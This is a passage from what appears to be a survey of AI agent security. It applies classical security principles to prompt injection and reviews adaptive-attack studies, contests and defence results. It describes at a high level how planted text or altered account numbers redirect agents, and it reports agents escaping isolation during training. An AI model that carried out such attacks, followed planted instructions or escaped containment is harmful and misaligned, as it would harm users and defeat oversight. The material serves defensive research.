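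| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where possible | A payment needs the agent's request and the user's confirmation |
| Least privilege | Give each program only what its job requires | The agent can pay one bill and cannot send email |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | One customer's agent has no memory in common with another's |
| Psychological acceptability | Make the protection easy to use correctly | The user sees the payee and amount in a form they can check |

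Ordinary code can apply most of these principles around an agent. Complete mediation is harder because, as Saltzer and Schroeder note, it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. An agent's transfer request always comes from the harness under the user's account, whether the user or a stranger's text prompted it. The monitor can therefore identify the account but not who prompted the request. Labels such as those in CaMeL and FIDES are meant to supply that missing information.

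Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice in conventional software, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Anderson's monitor depends on both of the neglected principles, so people building agents cannot assume the software industry already has good habits for them to copy.

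### Reading lowers trust

The Air Force was mainly worried about secrets getting out. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) addressed the opposite danger, that bad data might corrupt good data. It gave every program and piece of data an integrity level, which indicates how far to trust it, and proposed three alternative policies for using the levels.

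Lecture notes from Purdue University compare integrity policies by how much trust each places in programs. The ring policy lets a program read anything, assuming it will process bad input correctly. Strict integrity forbids a program to read anything below its own integrity level or write to anything above it, because bad input may contaminate the program. The low-water-mark policy allows a program to read lower-level objects but then lowers the program's level. After a program *s* reads an object *o*, its new level is min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)), where *i* is the integrity level.

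The ring policy would be a poor choice for an agent, since prompt injection works because models do not process bad input correctly. Strict integrity would prevent the agent from opening the bill. The low-water-mark policy would let the agent open it, but the agent's integrity level would then fall to the bill's. Narisetty and colleagues combine this rule with the ban on writing upwards, so an agent that has read untrusted text can no longer authorise a consequential action. Only confirmation through a trusted channel can lift the restriction.

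Biba's rule works for agents with its logic unchanged, whichever model the agent uses. But it blocks honest bills as well as altered ones, which makes the agent less useful.

### What a database can do that a model cannot

A fix inside the model would avoid this drawback, because the agent could then read anything safely. SQL injection has such a fix, the parameterised query. The database parses the command before it inserts the user's text, so nothing the user types can change the command's structure.

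Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with other flaws that mix data with commands. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data overwrites memory that controls the program, and processors now limit the damage by blocking the execution of memory that holds data. Browsers and websites limit cross-site scripting by encoding visitors' text and restricting where scripts may come from. In both cases, these structural changes worked better than trying to recognise malicious input. Prompt injection is the only flaw in the group that still has no structural fix.

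In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C warns against taking the comparison between the two too far. He explains that a database handles instructions and data differently, while a model uses both only to predict the next token, a short piece of text, from all the tokens so far. Training a model to prefer instructions, marking passages as data and detecting attacks all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. There may therefore never be a complete cure, and David C advises readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

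David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program with special authority that someone without that authority tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a model "inherently confusable" and recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the whole system can do. The post also endorses a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the information it is processing. This is close to Biba's low-water-mark policy. Whoever altered the bill has no right to move the user's money, so an agent that has read the bill should not have that right either.

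Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not make it safe for an agent to pay a bill. A parameterised query guarantees that a value is treated as a value, but not that it is correct. Christodorescu and colleagues make a similar point about agents. If a model acts on data, its later outputs must reflect that data, so an attacker can influence a tool's arguments without the model following any planted instruction. When hardware made data non-executable, attackers reused code that was already in memory. An attacker who changes only the account number on a bill similarly reuses a transfer that the user requested.

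The nearest equivalent to a parameterised query is outside the model, in the program that CaMeL's planner writes before the agent reads the file.

### Instructions the agent needs

Strict separation of instructions from data would also stop agents from doing legitimate work. For example, an agent paying a bill ought to follow the bill's instruction to quote a reference number with the payment, even though that instruction is in untrusted text. Agents also learn how to use a tool from its documentation, and some load packages of instructions called skills.

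Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to programs that load new code while running. A web browser does so on almost every page, and it stays reasonably safe because it tracks which address each script came from and can restrict what the script may access. An agent's harness usually has much less information about where an instruction in the prompt came from. It also cannot reliably let an instruction affect the payment reference but not the payee, unless something outside the model checks each argument.

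*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a later position paper by many of the same researchers, treats the separation of instructions from data as one of three main research problems. It asks for a precise definition of separation and questions whether existing definitions capture prompt injection. It is also unknown whether a useful model could provably satisfy such a definition. An agent would then need a rule for deciding which new instructions to follow. In conventional programs, a comparable rule called control-flow integrity limits where execution may jump next, but agents have no equivalent for instructions in natural language.

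### When the monitor is a model

A developer might instead ask a second model whether each transfer looks legitimate. This would make the second model part of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure.

Christodorescu and colleagues raise several objections. If a monitor is right 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases it gets wrong. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attackers may do better, because they can search for inputs that look harmless but change the model's decision. No one can currently prove that a model will always apply a policy correctly.

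Security can depend on probabilities. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that cryptography does, with known bounds based on mathematical problems believed to be hard. Nobody has a comparable bound for a language model when an attacker chooses its input.

One partial remedy is to check the model's decisions against facts the attacker cannot change. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of SkillFence, which corrects a voice assistant's misunderstandings by consulting the user's browsing history and installed apps. In the bill errand, a bank's record of past payments could provide these facts, as it does in ROPE. More generally, though, Christodorescu and colleagues say that provable defences built on a probabilistic trusted base may be impossible.

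### Where to put the check

A monitor must be placed at a point that every action passes through and where the actions are still meaningful. Operating systems have several layers for this purpose. The kernel can stop a browser from writing to a certain folder, but it has no information about what a particular cookie is for, so the browser controls cookies itself.

An agent has no such layers between the user's request and its low-level actions. If the bank provides a transfer tool, the monitor receives a payee and an amount. But if the agent uses the bank's website, the monitor may receive only the screen position of a mouse click, so it can't apply a rule about payees. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch a "semantic gap". The gap is wider still for an agent with a command line, because many commands may achieve the same result.

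Christodorescu and colleagues describe one way to narrow the gap for browser agents. The ceLLMate system checks the messages the browser sends to websites, because a payment must eventually appear in one of them whatever the agent clicked. But each website's operators have to supply information about what its messages mean.

Complete mediation is a general principle, but applying it takes new engineering for each kind of agent. A monitor that works on named tools may need to run at a different layer to protect an agent that uses a browser.

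### From a request to a policy

A monitor also needs rules to enforce. The developer of an Android app writes it for a particular purpose and chooses its permissions from a list. The user can then approve them, and experts can inspect the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to inspect, and often only the user knows what it is about to do.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, but by now the agent's prompt contains whatever strangers have written on the page. Erasing the prompt before writing a new policy would be secure, but the agent would lose its earlier work. The same problem arises in the bill errand if the user later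 asks the agent to tell a flatmate that the bill is paid, because the agent then needs permission to send a message while the text of the bill is still in its prompt.

Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated both parts of this problem in 1975. They described having to change permissions as a severe complication, and warned that people will make mistakes if they have to translate their needs into a very different specification language.

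*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment as a criterion for correctly translating natural-language instructions *N* into a formal policy *P*. Both must authorise the same actions in every state the deployed agent can reach. If *P* permits more than *N*, an attacker may be able to use the difference, and if it permits less, the agent may be unable to finish its task.

This requires settling what the words in the request refer to. The file may contain two invoices, or a late fee the user did not know about, and the policy has to specify whether "the bill" includes them. Somebody then has to check that the policy *P* matches the request *N*, but any automatic judge of natural language is itself probabilistic. It might become reliable enough if users had to phrase requests in a restricted form, or if the policy language were simpler. The translator should also have a limit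 on how far its policy can depart from the request, and should be able to revise the policy as the task develops. Existing systems typically have a language model write the policy without checking that it matches the request. Progent's solver, for example, detects when a new policy grants extra permissions, but cannot determine whether the original permissions were right.

Even mutual entailment would not be enough for the bill errand. A policy that allows one payment to the account in the file fully matches what the user said, but it would still allow a payment to the thief. The user never mentioned an account number, so the right one has to come from somewhere other than the user's request.

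### Labels that spread to everything

Tracking labels through a program is an old technique that can classify outputs as more secret than they are. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a system called ADEPT that tracked the classification of everything a program read and gave any output the highest classification among those inputs, whether or not the secret parts had affected the result.

Tracking data with security labels is harder in a language model because the model processes everything in its prompt together. If inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ carry the labels *L*(*x*₁) to *L*(*x*ₙ), the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries their union, *L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₙ). Suppose an agent reads a private medical letter and then opens the electricity bill. Its payment request is now confidential because of the letter and untrusted because of the bill. A rule against sending medical information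 to companies would block the payment, even though the letter had nothing to do with it. As the agent keeps working, everything it produces ends up with every label, which defeats the purpose of labelling, a problem security researchers call label explosion.

FIDES and CaMeL reduce the problem by keeping some data out of the main model's prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to track labels through the model itself. Researchers could measure how much information each input contributes to an output, change or remove an input to see whether the agent's action changes, or trace an input's influence through the model's internal workings. In the example, removing the letter should not change the payment, while removing the bill should make the account number disappear.

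These methods would replace a cautious rule that never misses an influence with an estimate that might miss some. Measuring the amount of information seems especially risky for payments, because an account number is only a few digits long but determines who gets the money.

A policy can also allow controlled exceptions. Declassification permits the release of a particular secret, and endorsement lets the agent treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. When a user confirms the payee, they endorse the account number. A digital signature could show that the bill came from the electricity company, but not that the bill was correct. How finely the system labels text also matters. If the whole file has a single label, one line that a stranger could have edited makes all of it untrusted.

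### Eleven attacks on real products

Both position papers examine the same eleven published attacks on AI products and record which security principles each attack violated. Their threat model assumes an attacker who can influence text or files that the agent encounters but cannot access the model's internals. The results of the attacks included stolen emails, leaked passwords and other credentials, and control over a user's account or computer.

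| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 of 11 | ChatGPT sent a user's later conversations to an attacker |
| Least privilege | 6 of 11 | The coding agent Devin could expose all its files to the internet |
| Complete mediation | 3 of 11 | Microsoft 365 Copilot searched private data without checking that the user had authorised it |
| Tamper resistance | 2 of 11 | ChatGPT's long-term memory stored a stranger's instructions |
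| Allowance for human error | 2 of 11 | An agent controlling a computer ran a stranger's commands |

The counts are approximate because the table of results in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* omits some violations included in the paper's descriptions of the attacks. The table leaves out a violation of least privilege in the ChatGPT memory attack and two violations in an attack on the code editor Cursor. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the paper by Christodorescu and colleagues. Many of his attacks steal data, which may partly explain why every attack violated secure information flow.

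The classification shows that the old principles describe these failures well. It is weaker evidence that enforcing them would have prevented the attacks without unreasonable drawbacks, because the papers support this claim with argument rather than tests of rebuilt products. Some proposed remedies would clearly have drawbacks. For example, requiring consent whenever an agent copies text from a web page into a command line would limit what the agent can do and leave the user to decide whether the text is safe.

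### Four agents like OpenClaw

Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can install skills written by strangers. They compared it with IronClaw, a rewrite that emphasises security; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small core; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running OpenClaw inside a sandbox. All four ran with the same model, Qwen3.5-122B, and mostly default settings, although the researchers turned on Nanobot's recommended sandbox.

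The attacker in these tests knew the source code and default settings, and could message the agent or supply a malicious skill. This is more access than a stranger has in the bill errand. Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded, grouped by the protection that should have stopped them.

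| Protection | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Filtering of messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protected logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
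| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The comparison between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is the most informative, because NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox with a network filter. Adding these stopped five attacks, four of which tried to reach protected parts of the system. It stopped none of the five attacks that crossed boundaries between users or skills. Those boundaries would have to exist inside OpenClaw, where different tools put their results into the same prompt. Anderson warned in 1972 that a system has little chance of becoming secure if its designers add security afterwards. The NemoClaw results suggest more specifically that security added later can protect the computer from the agent but cannot easily separate information the agent has already mixed together.

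Two attacks worked on all four agents. One obtained another user's data, and the other made the agent send messages to people it had no reason to contact. None of the agents isolated tasks from one another the way an operating system isolates programs. IronClaw's lower total is partly due to its smaller set of features, since four of the sixteen attacks did not apply to it.

### Would a more robust model be enough?

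Some people argue that better models will make all this machinery unnecessary. Training and filters can greatly reduce successful attacks, while monitors take effort to build and block some legitimate work. Pirch and colleagues provide some evidence on this by repeating their attacks with other models. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw, the agent with the fewest protections, but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw, which was built for security.

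The OpenClaw result probably overstates how well GPT-5.5 resists attacks, because the researchers did not adjust the attacks that failed. In the one IronClaw attack that it resisted, GPT-5.5 still looked up another user's secret, although it hid part of the secret in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first refused the same request but complied after a simple prompt injection. Later models may well do better, but attackers who adapt have repeatedly defeated defences that depend on a model's training.

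*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models are useful but objects to relying on them alone. Requests in natural language can be ambiguous, and a model may respond differently after a small change to its input. An explicit policy may be wrong, but it gives the same answer each time. Resistance to planted instructions also does not protect the user from an altered account number.

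### Would containment hold a more capable model?

Some object that a sufficiently capable agent will find a way around any system meant to confine it. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolation during internal training and evaluation and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the protections around those agents did not fully apply the classical principles, so their failure does not show that containment is impossible.

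This reply is fair, since the failure of incomplete protection reveals little about complete protection, but the same explanation could be given for every future escape. The paper also concedes that containment is hard to build and check when it depends on large, general-purpose software, so Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small enough to analyse still matters. The objection is stronger if agents need so many tools and services that the trusted part of the system cannot stay small.

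Developers can tighten a policy outside the model without repeating every earlier test, provided the monitor works correctly and the meaning of its rules stays the same. Under those conditions, removing a permission cannot make a previously forbidden action possible. Retraining a model, by contrast, may fix one weakness and introduce another. This advantage of an external policy grows more important as models improve.

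### Proving the code correct

Analysing the trusted code has recently become much easier. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, used to require years of expert work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its Claude model had written such proofs for open-source software. Software can check these proofs, so users do not have to trust the model that wrote them.

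A reference monitor is a natural candidate for formal proof because it should be small and have a precise job. A proof could show, for example, that the monitor never allows a transfer to an account outside the user's approved list, but it could not show that the list contains the right accounts, or that a user who asked the agent to pay "the bill" wanted to pay everything in the file. Proving either would require a formal specification of what somebody intended, and nobody has one.

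## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

A proof can cover a monitor's code, but nobody can yet prove much about a language model or a filter built from one. The evidence for those parts comes from attempts to break them, and it is weak if the attempts were weak.

### The lesson from image classifiers

In the 2010s, researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and many papers proposed defences that stopped the attacks then in use. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, broke published defences of this kind with variants of simple, known attacks. Success against old attacks was little evidence of how a defence would do against an attacker who had studied it.

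Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that researchers largely forgot this lesson when they turned to language models. Many test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks. Others run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and don't adapt it to the defence. Because the lists are short, a defence trained on similar examples may learn to recognise those attacks and few others, while a real attacker can write new ones.

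A fixed list of attacks can also become too weak to test a defence. AgentDojo's usual attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in these tests, even when the model had no defence, so any defence added to it would have received a perfect score. An adaptive attack succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

### Four choices in designing a test

Adaptive tests can differ greatly in difficulty. The first choice in designing one is what the attacker knows. Some attackers have the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to a text affects the output, while others can only send text and read the reply. It also matters whether the attacker knows the defence and the user's task. An attacker who knows that the user is about to pay an electricity bill can write text for that task, but one who knows only that the user has an assistant needs text that works for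 many different requests.

The attacker also needs feedback to improve on a failed attempt. AutoDojo's attacker learns only whether each attempt worked. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker a filter's confidence score, which shows when a failed attempt came close. In the Microsoft contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), contestants learned which parts of their attack had succeeded but never saw the assistant's reply. An attacker who alters a real bill may get no feedback until the money arrives.

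The number of attempts an attacker gets ranges from one per case in AgentDojo's ordinary tests to 800 in those by Nasr and colleagues, and Microsoft's contestants could keep trying for weeks. These tests don't penalise failed attempts, whereas a real company might notice hundreds of strange invoices. Nasr and colleagues defend large budgets because they want to measure the defence's strength, and a defence that can be broken with a day of rented computing does not provide the kind of security that cryptography does.

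Finally, the tester has to define a successful attack. Usually an attack succeeds if the agent makes the attacker's tool call with the right arguments, though some tests also require the agent to hide the call from the user. The score may be the share of runs that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one run succeeds, and the two can differ widely. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7% of all runs, but that at least one run succeeded in 30% of scenarios.

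Automated scoring of attacks needs checking too. Nasr and colleagues found that a trained attacker sometimes raised its score without achieving its goal, so they verified the successful attacks by hand. Hofer and colleagues used a language model to guide their attacker, but only about half of the attacks it rated as successful against one small model had worked. They took their final results from AgentDojo's standard programmed checks instead.

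### Kinds of attacker

A gradient-based attacker uses a model's parameters to calculate which small changes to a text make a chosen output more likely. A reinforcement-learned attacker is a language model trained by rewarding successful attacks. A model-driven attacker is a language model that proposes attacks and revises them in response to feedback, without special training. Human attackers do the same by hand, often in contests with cash prizes.

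### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Of the twelve defences they chose, three change the prompt, for example by marking untrusted text (Spotlighting) or by repeating the user's request after it (prompt sandwiching). Another three train the model on examples of attacks, and four are filters. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about, such as whether the model can still repeat a secret word after reading the suspicious text.

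Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attacker they thought most likely to beat each defence. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

They tested eight of the defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with a model-driven attacker. They left out the Banking suite, which contains the bill errand, because they considered it less realistic. For seven of the eight defences, the table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the attack succeeded and the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

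| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
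| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

The eighth, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta trained to resist planted instructions. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack raised this to 96%. StruQ, another defence that relies on training, failed in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model perform a task other than the user's with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The last two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are for jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

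PIGuard held up best among the filters, but an agent using it completed only about half as many tasks as an undefended one. Some defences seem to have helped GPT-5 Mini, but Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to remove most of that benefit, and they note that results varied a lot between runs.

Knowing how MELON works helped the attacker, but most attacks succeeded without that knowledge. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, 76% of attacks beat MELON when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% did when the attacker had its paper and code.

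We can conclude little about CaMeL from these results. Nasr and colleagues left out defences like CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted data, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They suggest testing such defences on tasks where the plan has to depend on the data. All twelve defences they tested depend at some point on a model's response to the attacker's text.

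### People against the automated attacker

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest alongside the automated tests, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated attacker attempted, at least one contestant succeeded. The automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them.

The humans did better partly because the contest pooled many people's efforts, while the automated attacker had a single run of up to 800 tries. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the automated attacker, and the other two did worse than the attacker.

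The contest also shows that the share of successful attempts is a poor measure of a defence. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. A filter is very unlikely to help an attacker, so the difference probably reflects which attackers were trying and how much they had already learned. The same caution applies to MELON, which appeared to cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4% in another scenario.

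### Gradient-based attacks lose ground

Seven months before that study, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, using gradient-based attacks. They tested eight prompting, filtering and training defences on 100 cases with two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The attacker had full access to the model and the defence, and succeeded more than half the time against every defence.

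Defences often performed much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. One filter detected 61% of the original attacks on the Vicuna agent but only 1% of the adapted ones. The Llama agent had looked safe without any defence because only 9% of the original attacks succeeded, but more than 50% of adaptive attacks succeeded even with defences in place. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks, and both models are now very old.

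Gradient-based attacks have since looked much weaker. Hofer and colleagues compared a gradient-based attack with a model-driven one on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model, the gradient-based attack succeeded 24.1% of the time, while the model-driven attack succeeded 45.2% of the time without access to the model's parameters. In a smaller test, random changes worked about as well as changes guided by gradients.

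A company like OpenAI does not release its models' parameters, so an attacker has to build a gradient-based attack on another model and hope it transfers. Attack texts built on Qwen3-4B still worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One set reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hofer and colleagues ran direct gradient-based attacks only on models with about four billion parameters. The evidence that newer models resist gradient-based attacks therefore comes from transferred ones, and an attacker with a frontier model's parameters might do better.

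Model-driven attacks, by contrast, improve when the attacker gets a better model. Hofer and colleagues had the attacker write a single text meant to work across many tasks. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker raised the success rate from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B, and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. A defence that passes an adaptive test may therefore fail the same test a year later, even if the defence hasn't changed.

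GPT-5 often resisted by asking the user a question before acting. The test counts this as a failed attack because no user is there to answer. A real user might notice the problem or might agree.

### What a defence costs the attacker

A defence that attackers can eventually beat may still be useful if beating it takes a lot of work. LLMail-Inject provides some of the best evidence on this. Its contestants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message to an address the organisers set. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. They knew how each defence worked, but not the assistant's system prompt or the exact name of its email tool.

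In the first of two phases, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the defence and trigger the tool with the right arguments, and contestants found it hard to do all three at once. Among emails that the defences detected, about 19% triggered the tool, compared with 4% of undetected emails. Changes that helped an email avoid detection seem to have made it less likely to trigger the tool.

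The table covers the first phase. The averages in the second column include only teams that eventually succeeded, and the figures behind them vary greatly between teams. The third column covers a scenario in which contestants had to steal a figure from another email and the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Average attempts before first success | Share of teams that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
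| Text classifier | 89 | 60% |
| TaskTracker, which looks for signs inside a model that its task has changed | 159 | 44% |
| Language model as judge | 506 | 32% |
| All of these plus Spotlighting | not reported | 17% |

Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the judge on the first-phase emails that had triggered the tool, and it detected 99.4% of them. Even so, nearly a third of the teams that had tried to beat it in the data-theft scenario had succeeded.

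Microsoft strengthened the defences for the second phase, and nobody beat the full combination when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant. Because Microsoft changed several parts at once, the results don't show which change mattered. Nasr and colleagues, however, report that combining filters did not stop their attacks. Their automated attacker received filter scores after each attempt, which Microsoft's contestants did not. The contest is good evidence that combining defences makes attacks much harder, but weaker evidence that a better-equipped attacker would fail.

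Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed contest emails on models that had not been part of the contest. The emails succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5. They also succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, which had an attack success rate below 5% on older benchmarks. A fixed set of attacks written by hundreds of inventive people is therefore a harder test than one built from a few templates, but it still cannot adapt to a new defence.

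### The Gray Swan competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a larger test of models in late 2025 with several AI developers and the UK and US government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it.

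The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation before writing their text and faced no filters. Most models also ran with their reasoning turned off.

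A model's resistance to attack depended partly on the kind of agent it was running. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time when it called named tools and 16.2% when it operated a computer through screenshots. Across all models, however, agents that called named tools were the most vulnerable and coding agents were the least. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, resembled the data developers use in safety training.

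They then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Replayed attacks are therefore a poor test of a strong new model, because most of them first succeeded against weaker ones. Only 44 of the 2,679 had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

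### The position in late 2026

By October 2026, attacks from the Gray Swan competition were succeeding less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to a Google safety report cited in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). In November, however, Kurakin, Karande and their colleagues at Google DeepMind described an automated attacker that beat every model they tried it on.

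Kurakin and colleagues tested models against an attacker made up of 16 cooperating agents, all running the same language model. The agents shared up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios and could not read the defending model's reasoning. A model counted as resisting a scenario only if every try failed. The table gives the percentage of scenarios each model resisted.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
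|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant model, but it still failed in about a third of scenarios at the full budget. A tester who had only the Flash models as attackers would have found no failures, even with an adaptive test that allowed 150 tries per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon was also the strongest attacker in the study, so nobody has yet measured how well it resists a more capable attacker in these scenarios.

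Other changes to the attacker also lowered resistance. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon and could read the defender's reasoning, Argon's resistance at 150 tries fell from 100% to 92%. In another comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of scenarios when Gemini 4 Argon attacked it without any record of earlier successes, but only 5% when Argon could build up such a record from one scenario to the next. In the main tests, the attacker had a record from earlier runs against an older Gemini model but could not add to it, so an attacker that could add to its record might have succeeded more often than the table suggests.

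Gemini 4 Argon's failure in 34% of scenarios is consistent with the figure of less than 1% for replayed attacks because the tests used different attacks. The first allowed up to 320 fresh attempts at each scenario, while the second reused old texts that people had written against other models. The attacker's goals also differed. Kurakin and colleagues used harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor.

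Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows planted instructions at all, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that would follow an instruction to record a blood pressure reading might still refuse to send money to a stranger, so the study probably overstates how often the same attacker could cause serious harm. They argue, plausibly, that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps to cause harm, but they did not test this.

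The scenarios were also synthetic, with Gemini writing the tools and tasks. Each test covered only the agent's next turn after it read the planted text. The study included no Claude or GPT models. For the Gemini models, the researchers turned off all safety classifiers and other protections outside the model, so the results measure the model's own resistance, and a complete product could be considerably safer.

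One small comparison did keep Google's outer protections on. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker and a budget of 25 tries, the method succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while an existing open-source attacker succeeded in 2. Six of 80 is far below the failure rate in the main tests, but the attacker was weaker, the budget was smaller and the goals were harmful, so we can't tell how much the outer protections contributed.

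### Training a model against its attacker

Developers can also use automated attackers to strengthen their own models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with an attacker of the same name. During training, GPT-Red attacked a varied group of models that were learning at the same time. It earned a reward when it made one of them misbehave, and the defending models earned rewards for resisting while still completing the user's task. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of one of its recent GPT-5 models.

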